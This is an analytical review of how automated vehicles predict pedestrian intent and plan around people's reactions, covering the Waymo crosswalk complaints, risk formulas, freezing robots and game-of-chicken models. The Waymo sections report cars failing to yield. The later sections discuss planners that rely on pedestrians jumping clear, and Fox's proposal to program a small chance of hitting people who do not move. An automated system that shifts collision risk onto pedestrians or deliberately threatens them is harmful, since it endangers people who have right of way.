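A person at the kerb may not have decided yet. Evidence-accumulation models describe the decision as a running total of evidence that it is safe to go. In a simple version, the total E changes over each short interval Δt as follows:

E(t + Δt) = E(t) + d(t) × Δt + noise

The drift d(t) is high when the car is far away or slowing down, and low or negative when the car is close and keeps its speed. The noise represents errors of perception. The person starts to cross when E reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, E starts at 0, and we ignore noise. If the car brakes and the drift is 0.5 per second, the person sets off after two seconds. If the car keeps its speed and the drift is 0.1 per second, E would take ten seconds to reach the threshold, and the car will have passed before then. Half a second of video from before the car brakes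 might look the same in both cases.

Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* that researchers have tested such models mainly on the decision to start crossing, or in simplified settings. Real pedestrians also slow down or pause before committing, and sometimes step out and then return to the kerb. Wang and colleagues use a related approach in their simulation, where the pedestrian updates its estimate of each car's motion every 0.3 seconds and can stop, walk, run or step back.

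Several experiments and field studies support the idea that pedestrians respond to the car's movement. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) found that people in Boston revise their estimate of a car's arrival time as it changes speed, and seem to treat a later arrival as a signal to go. They also leave themselves less time when cars are faster. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) reports that people tend to take a low speed as a sign that the car is yielding, especially when it is near, and cross more readily when it stops farther back.

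Many people wait to cross until they have almost conclusive evidence of what the car will do. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants pressed a button when they would start to cross as an automated car approached. When the car yielded, more than 90 per cent waited until it had stopped or nearly stopped. When it did not yield, 92 per cent waited until it had passed. Participants presumably wanted to cross equally in both cases, since the task was the same, but a dataset would label most of them as crossing in the first case and as not crossing in the second.

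Observations of ordinary traffic support this. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017) found that at places without a traffic signal, most pedestrians who crossed did so after the driver slowed or stopped. Looking at the car was a strong sign that a pedestrian wanted to cross, but those who looked did not always cross. Some waved the driver on or hesitated even when the driver slowed.

### The San Francisco crosswalk dispute

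In December 2024, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, described stepping onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco as Waymo cars approached, looking at each car and waiting to see whether it would stop (Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). Over a week, he recorded more than a dozen that did not.

Fowler tried to cross more than 20 times, and the cars stopped about three times in ten, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*. Crossing with a second person or putting one foot into the street made the cars stop only sometimes, in both heavy and light traffic. Darting into the street made a car stop. The road's speed limit is 35 miles per hour. *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, a blog post about the column, notes that many human drivers in the videos did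 not stop either.

Waymo replied that its cars use "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, to predict whether someone is about to cross or just standing. They also use the speed and distance of other vehicles, and may not stop if the cars beside them don't yield. The company did not admit to breaking the law but said it could improve how its cars interact with pedestrians.

Fowler objected that a prediction should not override a law meant to protect pedestrians. California's *Vehicle Code section 21950*, as given by Public.Law, requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian "crossing the roadway" in a marked crosswalk, or in an unmarked one at an intersection. It also forbids pedestrians to step suddenly into the path of a dangerously close car or to stop in a crosswalk unnecessarily. Someone who pauses to check that a car will yield has a good reason to stop and is taking the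 care that the law demands, although Waymo could argue that a person who has stopped is not crossing. Drivers must also take due care around anyone within a crosswalk, moving or not. Under the section's wording, the duty to yield does not depend on how confident a driver is that the person will continue.

The exchange suggests that predicting a pedestrian will not cross could cause the pedestrian to wait. Fowler stops to find out what the car will do. If the software treats standing still as a sign that Fowler does not intend to cross, the car keeps going, so Fowler stays put. Neither Fowler's trials nor Waymo's reply proves this. The cars might have continued because those in the next lane did, or because they were too close to stop comfortably, and some did stop when Fowler behaved the same way. The crossing probabilities that the cars calculated in those encounters would help to settle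 the question.

Phil Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the cars should stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the road at a marked crosswalk, which might encourage other drivers to do the same. Waymo has since made its cars more assertive in general. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes a senior product director at the company who said the cars became disruptive when they were too passive. One San Francisco pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front.

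Waymo also reported 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That is important evidence about injuries, but it cannot settle the crosswalk dispute, because driving past a waiting pedestrian is not counted as a crash.

Complaints continued in 2026. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation of hundreds of alleged incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Police in California previously could not ticket a car without a driver, but the state has adopted rules that let them cite the operator.

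In late August, a two-year-old fell in another San Francisco crosswalk as a Waymo moved off from a stop sign. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the father pushed a stroller between the child and the car and believed this had prevented a collision. Waymo said the car had detected both the father and the child and had already stopped. Neither account shows that a prediction of intent was at fault.

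### How a wrong probability shifts harm

A crossing probability enters the risk formula through the chance of a collision. Let q be the probability that a person steps out, c the probability of a collision if they do, and H the resulting harm. If the person is safe as long as they stay put, their risk is

R = q × c × H

Suppose the software estimates a 1 per cent chance that someone who has paused at a crosswalk will step out if the car keeps its speed, but the true chance for people who pause like this is 6 per cent. With c = 0.5 and H = 0.6, the planner calculates a risk of 0.003, while the real risk is 0.018. If the planner counts the delay and discomfort of braking as 0.010, the car keeps going, although the same rule would have made it brake if the probability had been right.

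Changing the weights may not help. Doubling the weight on this person's risk raises the calculated cost to 0.006, which is still below the cost of braking. The prediction error also lowers the average-risk term and can bring a dangerous trajectory under the risk ceiling. The maximin term ignores probability, so the error would not affect it as long as the planner still counted the collision as possible. A rule written to treat all pedestrians alike can therefore give less protection to someone who stops to look than to someone who walks straight out, even if both have the same destination and the same risk of injury.

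But an estimate of 1 per cent may be correct if the car keeps its speed, because few people step in front of a fast car. In that case the pedestrian waits and nobody gets hurt, but the pedestrian loses time and, at a crosswalk, their right of way. The Munich planner counts the car's travel time but not the pedestrian's, so nothing in its calculation favours slowing down for someone who will predictably wait.

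The published scores do not show how common either problem is. A planner that multiplies by q needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5 per cent of people given a 5 per cent chance of crossing should cross. Accuracy, precision and recall do not measure calibration. Landry and Akhloufi also gave crossings extra weight in training to make up for their rarity, which tends to push the raw probabilities too high. Even probabilities that are right on average can be too low for people who pause and too high for people who walk briskly along the kerb.

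Predicting too many crossings is also a problem, because it causes delays and hard braking. Maxwell reports that an empty Waymo stopped suddenly in a Denver street and three human-driven cars crashed in a chain reaction. The police did not blame the Waymo, and cited one of the drivers for following too closely. Maxwell does not say why the Waymo stopped, but the crash shows that unexpected braking can endanger people in the cars behind. If a planner brakes whenever q exceeds some threshold, the choice of threshold is part of the harm-allocation rule. A low threshold protects people who hesitate and puts more of the burden on passengers and following traffic.

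A single value of q doesn't show how the pedestrian's behaviour depends on what the car does, and no threshold can recover that information. Someone waiting at a crosswalk might have a 1 per cent chance of stepping out if the car keeps its speed and a 90 per cent chance if it slows down. *TrajFusionNet+* forecasts the car's speed from the previous half-second, but a planner has yet to choose that speed. To compare slowing down with keeping speed, the planner needs a plan-conditioned forecast, which predicts what the person will do under each option.

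## Planning that counts on people's reactions

Driving software usually predicts where everyone nearby will go, treats those paths as fixed, and then looks for a way between them, as the Munich planner does. Researchers call this approach predict-then-plan. It cannot represent a driver who makes room for a merging car, and in a crowd it can leave the planner with no acceptable path.

### Why robots freeze

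*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described this failure, known as the freezing robot problem, in robots that move among pedestrians. In a complex enough crowd, the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Vague forecasts seem the obvious culprit. A forecast that simply extends each person's current movement grows less certain with every step, until the places where people might be cover the whole floor. Sharper forecasts do help in thin crowds, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that even perfect ones would not solve the problem. Suppose the robot knows everyone's future path exactly. The lowest cost it can achieve is

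min c(robot's path, path 1, …, path n)

where the minimum is over the robot's own path, and c rises with the length of that path and with collisions. Each additional person takes up floor space and never frees any, so this minimum can rise but cannot fall. People walking shoulder to shoulder force the robot to go all the way around them, even if they would gladly let it through. Detours can be dangerous too. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to keep clear of people who were slipping past one another without difficulty.

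### Joint prediction

People get through crowds because everyone adjusts a little. Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together, as if the robot were one more pedestrian. Trautman starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, and multiplies them by a factor ψ that makes near-collisions unlikely:

p(all paths) ∝ ψ × p(robot's path) × p(path 1) × … × p(path n)

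For two paths a distance d apart, the factor is 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where α sets how strongly people avoid each other and h sets the distance at which they begin to. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 where two paths meet and about 0.99 where they are 3h apart. The robot follows its own path in the most probable combination of paths. If two people can open a gap by each moving half a step aside, the combination in which they both do so may become the most probable, even though forecasting each person separately did not predict it.

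Trautman rejected the simpler option of predicting people's paths given the robot's path. This assumes that everyone gives way and that the robot can control the crowd, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, nobody has priority. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the evidence of their movement outweighs the expectation that they will yield, and the robot goes around them.

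Trautman tested the idea over 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, reports that a planner ignoring cooperation was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs (63 per cent), compared with 21 of 108 (19 per cent) for the best joint planner. The joint planner made more of its runs in thin crowds, which lowered its unsafe rate. With the other planner's mix of crowd densities, that rate would have been about 32 per cent, which is half the other planner's rate rather than a third. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners consistently failed, and people steering the robot by remote control also found such crowds extremely difficult.

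### Choosing a plan for its effect on others

For cars, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, took a route much closer to the one Trautman had rejected. Their car works out how a human driver would respond to each of its possible plans, and picks the plan that turns out best for the car after that response. This is interaction-aware planning, and it amounts to one optimisation nested inside another:

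human's response to plan u = the action v that maximises R_human(u, v)

car's plan = the u that maximises R_car(u, human's response to u)

Sadigh and colleagues estimated R_human from examples of human driving. They assumed that people usually, but not always, choose what is best for them, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(R_human). They then looked for the reward function that made the observed driving most probable. The planner, however, uses only the person's single best response.

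Suppose a self-driving car could merge ahead of a human driver or wait and merge behind. If the car merges ahead, the driver loses 1 point by braking and 10 by keeping speed, which leads to a near-collision, so the model predicts braking. The car gets 5 points for merging ahead if the driver brakes and 2 for merging behind, so it merges ahead. A predict-then-plan system that predicts the driver will keep speed would score merging ahead at, say, −100, and wait.

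But the driver might be looking at a phone. If the chance that the driver doesn't brake is f, merging ahead is worth 5(1 − f) − 100f, which is more than 2 only if f is below about 2.9 per cent. The right choice depends on a small probability that the best-response model sets to zero.

In simulation, the car did things nobody had programmed, such as merging in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocking two lanes so that the driver moved to a third, and reversing slightly at an intersection so that the driver went first. In a user study, the car seemed able to produce the intended reactions. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the method so that the car can also test how a driver responds, for instance by inching forward at an intersection to see whether it can go.

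*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the model as a leader-follower game, with the car as leader, but on the road nobody has agreed who leads. In *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020) simulated a lane change between two cars that each made an assumption about which of them was the leader. When the cars' assumptions matched, they finished in an average of 4.9 seconds if both expected the merging car to go behind, and 6.3 seconds if both expected it to go ahead. When each assumed it was the leader, they almost always failed to finish safely. When each assumed it was the follower, both gave way and neither achieved its aim within the ten-second limit.

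### Why conditioned forecasts make driving more assertive

The pedestrian at the crosswalk has a 1 per cent chance of stepping out if the car keeps its speed and a 90 per cent chance if it slows. If cars in the training data slowed half the time, a forecast that ignores the car's plan gives a 45.5 per cent chance in both cases. With a 50 per cent chance of a collision if the person steps out, and a harm of 0.6, the calculated risk of keeping speed is 0.137, so the car brakes. A plan-conditioned forecast puts that risk at 0.003 and shows that slowing down would mean waiting for the person to cross, so the car keeps going.

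If a car predicts people's movements without considering how they will react to its own plan, it makes room for movements that its approach would have prevented, but if it does consider their reactions, it can plan to use the space they give up out of caution. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, find this pattern across the research literature and report growing efforts to combine prediction and planning in ways that avoid both problems.

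Recorded traffic may make people seem more willing to yield than they are. Human drivers often wait for the other driver to slow before pulling out, so in the recordings nearly everyone yields to a car that pulls out. A planner that learns from these recordings, but pulls out without waiting for the other driver to slow, will meet more drivers who don't yield than it predicts.

### Breaking the circle between forecast and plan

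The car needs a forecast of how people will move to choose a plan, but that forecast depends on which plan it chooses. Two systems from 2026 handle this circularity differently. Both use SMART, a neural network that generates the movements of everyone in a scene one short step at a time, much as a language model generates text.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that begins with many random variations on the car's current plan. It groups similar variations, and SMART generates several possible reactions to a representative plan from each group. The planner averages each plan's cost over these reactions, giving more weight to the likelier ones, and adds a large penalty if the chance of a collision exceeds a threshold. A plan with cost S gets a weight proportional to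 exp(−(S − S_min)/β), where S_min is the lowest cost found and β controls how strongly the weighting favors low-cost plans. The car carries out the first step of the weighted average of the plans, and the planner repeats the process.

This method also leads the car to test other drivers. If a driver may or may not yield, the forecast includes both possibilities, which raises the calculated risk. Edging towards the next lane tends to show whether the driver will yield, because only a cooperative driver slows down. Plans that prompt a clear reaction therefore often score better, even though the formula contains no reward for gaining information.

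Mustafa and colleagues compared the planner with four simpler versions in three simulated situations, varying how cooperative the other drivers were.

| Planner | Completed lane changes | Collisions, on-ramp | Collisions, left turn | Deadlocks, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full version** | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| **Forecast ignores the plan** | 38% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| **Forecast uses only the previous plan** | 56% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
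| **Only the most likely reaction to each plan** | 63% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| **Reaction probabilities fixed over time** | 56% | 15% | 10% | 30% |

On the on-ramp, the three simpler planners that used conditioned forecasts all crashed more often than the one that ignored reactions, because they overestimated the chance that the approaching driver would yield. The full version never crashed there, but each situation was run only 20 times, and a planner with a true collision rate of 14 per cent would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 20 runs without a crash. The lane-change percentages are more consistent with 16 runs than with the stated 20.

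Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, assume that people react mainly to what a car is trying to do, and much less to its exact path. Their planner selects five different manoeuvres from the road layout, such as an early lane change or staying in lane at a lower speed. SMART forecasts people's reactions to each manoeuvre once. The planner then improves each manoeuvre separately over ten rounds, generating 24 variations per round and basing the next round on the best six. A penalty for drifting from the original manoeuvre keeps the forecast relevant. The car follows the plan with the highest score.

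The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort. They come from driving simulations based on nuPlan, a collection of recorded traffic.

| Forecast used by INTERACT | Difficult scenarios of many kinds | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditioned on the plan** | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| **Learned, but ignores the plan** | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| **Everyone keeps their current speed and direction** | 84.1 | 85.3 |

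Conditioning made almost no difference in the mixed scenarios. In the 30 lane-change scenarios, it helped the car make more progress, and the car caused no collisions with any of the three forecasts. TerraZero, which learned to drive by practising against itself and makes no explicit forecasts, beat INTERACT on two of the three benchmarks for which both have results.

The risk of relying on people's reactions was clearer when the penalty for drifting was removed. The car made more progress, but the share of scenarios in which it kept a safe time margin fell by more than six percentage points. It was using gaps that people were predicted to open for a somewhat different manoeuvre.

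### When perfect forecasts do not help

If plans depend so heavily on forecasts, better forecasts should produce better driving. Several members of the INTERACT team had tested this a year earlier in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025). They took existing systems that combine prediction with planning and replaced the systems' forecasts with the movements that other road users would actually make.

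Perfect forecasts didn't improve any of the planners much, and they made some worse. When perfect forecasts replaced its own, a planner called DTPP fell from 68.2 to 64.0 in common traffic scenarios and from 37.3 to 25.1 in rare, highly interactive ones. Another planner, DIPP, rose from 77.7 to 79.0 in common traffic but fell from 21.3 to 12.9 in the interactive scenarios. Removing forecasts usually lowered scores more, so the planners did use them. In one scene, DTPP hit a crossing pedestrian when it had a perfect forecast but avoided the same pedestrian when it relied on its own inaccurate one.

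Distelzweig and colleagues concluded that the planners considered too few good manoeuvres. When they gave a simple rule-based planner a wider choice, including lane changes, its score in the interactive scenarios rose from 42 to 64, although it still assumed that everyone else would keep the same speed and direction. A planner that never considers changing lanes can't make use of someone's willingness to let it in. The learned planners may also have adapted to the typical errors in their own forecasts, so that accurate forecasts made them perform worse.

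When nuPlan simulates reactions, only vehicles react, following a formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner's car does. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a planner has predicted pedestrians' reactions correctly, let alone that it relies on them fairly.

### Who does the avoiding

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian in the road. If the car keeps its speed and the pedestrian does nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6, so the risk is 0.06. But the forecast says that the pedestrian will notice the car and jump back in 95 per cent of the cases that would otherwise end in a collision. The risk is now

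0.10 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.003

The car's plan is the same in both calculations. The lower figure may be a correct estimate of the risk, but the entire reduction comes from what the pedestrian does. With braking again counted as 0.010, the planner brakes in the first case but keeps going in the second, because the conditioned forecast accounts for the pedestrian's ability to escape.

Counting on people's reactions can also reverse the effect of a term meant to protect them. Suppose the car's passenger faces a risk of 0.010. If the pedestrian's estimated risk is 0.06, the passenger is the safer of the two, and the equality term in the Munich formula favours reducing the pedestrian's risk. If the estimate is 0.003, the passenger appears worse off, and the same term favours shifting risk onto the pedestrian.

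A rule that never counted on anyone's effort would bring back the freezing robot problem. People step aside for one another all the time, and drivers slow down to let others merge. In Trautman's joint model, the robot makes such adjustments too. It seems fair for a rule to count on small, common adjustments like these, but not on a pedestrian jumping out of a car's way when the car could easily have removed the danger by braking. The pedestrian may fall or land in another lane and has no say in the arrangement, while braking would delay the car by only a few seconds.

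One way to write this into a planner is to calculate the risk a second time, on the assumption that nobody makes an emergency escape, and apply the risk ceiling to that figure. In the example, the ceiling would apply to 0.06. Another is to charge the car for each escape it forces. If p is the chance of a collision when the pedestrian does nothing, a the chance that they escape and e the charge, the cost is

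p(1 − a)H + p × a × e

With e = 0.1, the example's cost is 0.003 + 0.0095 = 0.0125, which is higher than the cost of braking, so the car brakes. Someone would have to choose e, as with the other weights. At present the charge can be zero. In Mustafa and colleagues' planner, every cost apart from collision risk depends only on the car's own movement, so forcing another driver to brake hard adds nothing to the cost as long as the driver succeeds.

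### People who cannot move fast

A 95 per cent chance of escape may be an average over very different people. Suppose nine pedestrians in ten always jump back in time, and the tenth, who walks with a stick, manages it half the time. The average is still 95 per cent, so the planner calculates a risk of 0.003 for everyone. The real risk is zero for the nine and 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03 for the tenth, and the planner would have braked if it had used that figure. If the tenth pedestrian is also frail, the harm value of 0.6 may be too low as well, because the Munich harm model leaves out age.

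Forecasting each person's reaction separately would correct part of this, so that the car brakes for the person with the stick and keeps going for the others. German and European rules against weighing people by personal characteristics do not obviously prevent such forecasts, because the software would predict how someone moves rather than decide how much their injury counts. The EU regulation also asks the system to take vulnerability into account. But a camera can't reliably show that someone is deaf, has poor eyesight or is too tired to react quickly, so the car would keep going for people whose difficulty it can't detect.

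The planner could instead assume that every pedestrian is as slow to escape as the person with the stick. It would then calculate a risk of 0.03 for each of the ten and brake for all of them, without having to classify anyone.

The planner in *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (Shu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this in one respect, because it gives pedestrians and cyclists on or near the road the highest right of way regardless of how fast they can move. It models them as more assertive, so the car does more of the adjusting. Pedestrians still respond to the car in the Nash equilibrium it searches for, so the car relies less on their efforts but still relies on them to some extent. Shu and colleagues tested the planner in simulation and on a university shuttle bus at an intersection with stop signs, but did not compare how it treated faster and slower pedestrians.

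If the car in the example were equally cautious towards everyone, it would brake for nine people who could have got out of the way, delaying its passengers and the traffic behind it. The nine might also notice that the car stops whether or not they move.

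## Crossing the road as a game of chicken

If a car always stops for people, they have little reason to keep out of its way. Millard-Ball analysed this as a game of chicken in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018, first published online in 2016). In this game, each of two players wants the other to give way, and both lose most if neither does.

Pedestrians usually give way today, even where they have priority, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver. Local habits also affect who yields. According to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*, drivers are more likely to yield in busy traffic or among unpredictable tourists. Where everyone expects pedestrians to wait, stepping out is more dangerous, which gives people another reason to wait.

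Millard-Ball points out in Planetizen that a good way to win at chicken is to prefer death to losing. A car designed to avoid collisions and obey the law cannot use this strategy.

### How much danger makes people wait

Suppose that waiting for a car to pass costs a pedestrian 4 seconds, and that the pedestrian considers a collision as bad as losing 1,000 seconds. If p is the chance that the car drives on, stepping out has an expected cost of p × 1,000 seconds. Waiting is better if

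p × 1,000 > 4, which means p > 0.4 per cent

The threshold is the loss from waiting divided by the loss from a collision, so it falls as people care more about avoiding a collision.

| Cost of a collision, in seconds | Chance of the car driving on above which a 4-second wait pays |
|---|---|
| **3** | None, even if the car is certain to drive on |
| **100** | 4% |
| **1,000** | 0.4% |
| **10,000** | 0.04% |
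| **1 million** | 0.0004% |

A thousand seconds is less than 17 minutes, far too low a value for a serious injury. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, put the harm of a real crash at millions of times the value of a second of commuting time. If a crash is as bad as losing 4 million seconds, a one-in-a-million chance of being hit is enough to make people wait, so a few drunk or distracted drivers can keep pedestrians on the kerb. But if the chance is zero, the expected harm from stepping out is also zero, however much people fear being hit.

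Every real car has some chance of failing to stop. Sensors and brakes can fail, and Millard-Ball assumes that the car can see far enough ahead and is slow enough to brake in time. But pedestrians act on what they believe the chance is, and nobody can learn from experience whether a car fails to stop once in a million times or never. After watching a hundred cars stop, people may step out even though the true chance is still higher than the risk they would accept.

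### Telling automated cars apart

Pedestrians can exploit an automated car only if they know it is automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports that Millard-Ball's analysis depends on pedestrians knowing this, and that while automated cars are still being introduced, people may wait because they are unsure who or what is driving.

Suppose that human drivers fail to stop 2 per cent of the time and automated cars never do. If a share s of the traffic is automated and all cars look alike, the chance that the next one fails to stop is 2% × (1 − s). A pedestrian who will cross only if that chance is at most 0.4 per cent keeps waiting until 80 per cent of cars are automated. If the threshold is 0.04 per cent, the pedestrian waits until 98 per cent are automated.

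If automated cars are easy to recognise, the same pedestrian can step out in front of them from the start and still wait for other cars. The danger then comes from mistaking a human-driven car for an automated one. If 5 per cent of the cars that the pedestrian takes for automated have human drivers, the chance that the next one drives on is 0.05 × 2 per cent = 0.1 per cent. That is below the threshold, so the pedestrian steps out, and one such crossing in a thousand ends in a collision. The injured pedestrians were all hit by human-driven cars, but they stepped out because they relied on the automated cars' rule.

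*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) assumes that a cyclist at a zebra crossing can always recognise an automated car. In the model, the cyclist rides out in front of an automated car and is safe because it stops, but waits about 94 per cent of the time when the driver is human. As the share of automated cars rises, collisions become rarer even though cyclists become bolder.

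Clear labels on automated cars would reduce the mistakes but make the cars easier to exploit. According to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019), some developers worried that people would behave differently around labelled cars and stop them from working properly. Driverless Futures, a British research project, replied that road users have a right to know what they are dealing with.

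### Three possible futures

Millard-Ball welcomes a future in which cities give their central streets to pedestrians, and expects some trips there to shift to walking and cycling. The cars' caution delays passengers and saves pedestrians time, but it need not injure anyone.

If cities choose fences and fines instead, pedestrians who break the law would also bear most of the liability for crashes, according to Scientific American. In Millard-Ball's third future, automated cars become so slow in town that people prefer to drive themselves. In that future, always yielding could lead to deaths if it keeps more dangerous drivers on the road.

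The same threshold applies to a fine as to a collision. If a pedestrian considers a fine as bad as losing two hours, or 7,200 seconds, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fine is an expected loss of 7.2 seconds. That is more than the 4 seconds saved by stepping out, so the pedestrian waits even though the car is certain to stop.

Michieli and Badia also find that a fine makes cyclists wait and automated cars drive on, but they change two of the cyclist's payoffs. The fine lowers the payoff for riding in front of a stopping car from 20 to 5. They also raise the payoff for waiting when the car stops too, from 3 to 15, because waiting is now the correct behaviour. With the fine alone, cyclists who expected the car to stop would still ride out, since riding would be worth 5 and waiting only 3.

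### Sequential Chicken

In a real encounter, both sides have several chances to slow down. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) therefore divides the encounter into a series of small games, called Sequential Chicken. Charles Fox, a researcher at the University of Lincoln, has since developed the model with several co-authors.

The car and the pedestrian approach the same point along two lines of squares. The car is y squares away and the pedestrian x. Each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They cannot stop, swerve or signal. If both are on the last two squares (0 and 1) at the same time, each receives a collision penalty. Otherwise they are penalized only for the time they take. Going slow for one turn puts a player one square behind, a delay of half a turn at full speed.

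The value of a position, V(y, x), is the pair of payoffs that the two players can expect if both play as well as possible from there. It depends on the values of the four positions that can follow:

V(y, x) = the equilibrium value of this game

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | V(y − 1, x − 1) | V(y − 1, x − 2) |
| **Car fast** | V(y − 2, x − 1) | V(y − 2, x − 2) |

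The full formula also counts turns so that it can penalize lost time. A computer solves it backwards, starting from the positions where someone has crossed or both have collided.

Suppose both are three squares away, a turn lasts one second, and a collision counts as a loss of 100 seconds. If both go fast, they collide. If both go slow, they are then two squares away, and every next move ends in a collision because neither can stop. They avoid a collision only if one goes slow and the other goes fast, in which case the slower one loses half a second. If nothing settles who should go slow, each does so with a probability of just under 50 per cent.

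Players rarely get that close. Each is unlikely to slow down at first, but becomes more likely to as the distance shrinks. Once one slows and the other does not, the one in front crosses first. There is always a small chance that they keep making the same choice until they collide, and Fox and colleagues conclude that the best strategies for both must allow for this.

The paper limits its conclusion to cases in which position is the only signal of intent. The conclusion also holds only if neither player can stop, whereas a real car and pedestrian can both stop, lose a few seconds and sort out who goes first.

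It is also unclear what the car gains. In a single game of chicken with the earlier numbers, a side that gives way loses 4 seconds, and a collision counts as a loss of 1,000 seconds for each side. At the equilibrium in which both choose at random, each goes ahead 0.4 per cent of the time, and they collide in 16 of every million encounters. The car's expected loss is 4 seconds if it gives way and 0.4% × 1,000 = 4 seconds if it goes ahead, so it does no better than a car that always yields. The pedestrian would lose nothing against a car that always yields, but now also loses 4 seconds on average. The threat helps the car only if people know about it before they step out and believe the car will carry it out.

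These players have equal amounts to lose. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reports that the side with more to lose in a collision gives way more often. Buying a heavy SUV could therefore be rational, at least until other people buy them too.

### A trial with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the model on 27 volunteers, who each crossed 20 times in front of a small one-person vehicle. The vehicle drove straight and used Sequential Chicken to choose between full and half speed. Its obstacle detection ignored pedestrians, so only the person on board could make an emergency stop, by releasing a handle.

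For safety, the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second. The volunteers had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their normal pace. They were told that the vehicle might let them pass or try to pass first. If the person on board had to stop it, the volunteer would count as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

Soni and Fox recorded 5,773 positions, of which 572 were conflicts, meaning that the pedestrian and the vehicle would collide if neither changed speed. Pedestrians eventually won 57 per cent of these conflicts. To produce more evenly matched contests, the experimenter started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian won and farther away after a pedestrian lost, so this figure does not show how often people would win on a street.

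How people yielded is better evidence for the model. Almost nobody had yielded at 4 metres from the collision point, almost everybody had by the time they reached it, and the model closely matched the rise in between. The match was poor within the last metre, where the model predicts that people yield about half the time but nearly all of them did.

In the best fit, a collision was only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Someone with that preference would never wait 4 seconds for a car. They might still slow down for one turn, which lost them about half a second in the trial, if the chance of a collision was above 0.5/3, or about 17 per cent. Soni and Fox would expect a figure of millions of seconds in real traffic, and had set the vehicle's figure at 100.

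Earlier experiments suggest that the fitted value depends heavily on the setting. When Camara and colleagues had 16 people play Sequential Chicken as a board game, the players seemed to care about saving time and hardly at all about collisions. They collided more often when the winner got two chocolates and the loser one, even though neither got any if they collided. According to Camara and Fox, pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory also behaved as if a collision were about as bad as losing 3 seconds. When participants faced a simulated car in virtual reality, the fitted value was close to infinite.

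The operator on board made three emergency stops. All three volunteers involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive if no one had been there to stop the vehicle. Three people's explanations are weak evidence, but they fit Millard-Ball's prediction that people take more risks when they trust something to stop the vehicle. If other volunteers felt equally safe, that could also explain the low collision value. The trial therefore supports the model's account of when people yield at very low speeds, but it does not show how much danger would make them yield to a car.

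### Keeping a real chance of collision

The two law commissions that advise on law reform in Britain had asked whether an automated vehicle should ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that anyone who did not move faced some chance of injury. Drawing on the model, Fox answered that a vehicle needs a credible threat to hit people or penalise them in some other way, with "some small probability of doing so formally programmed into the system". He expected vehicles to carry out the threat extremely rarely.

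The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission counted about 60 of the 125 people and organisations that responded to the question as strongly opposed to edging through. About 30 argued for it, mostly with restrictions. The law firm Mills & Reeve and the self-driving software company FiveAI pointed out that people already accept some risk when they step in front of a moving vehicle, and that these encounters would happen at low speed.

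The best argument for a deliberate risk comes from Millard-Ball's third future. If cars that always yield are so slow that people go back to driving themselves, and human drivers injure more people, giving the cars a small chance of not yielding might reduce total injuries.

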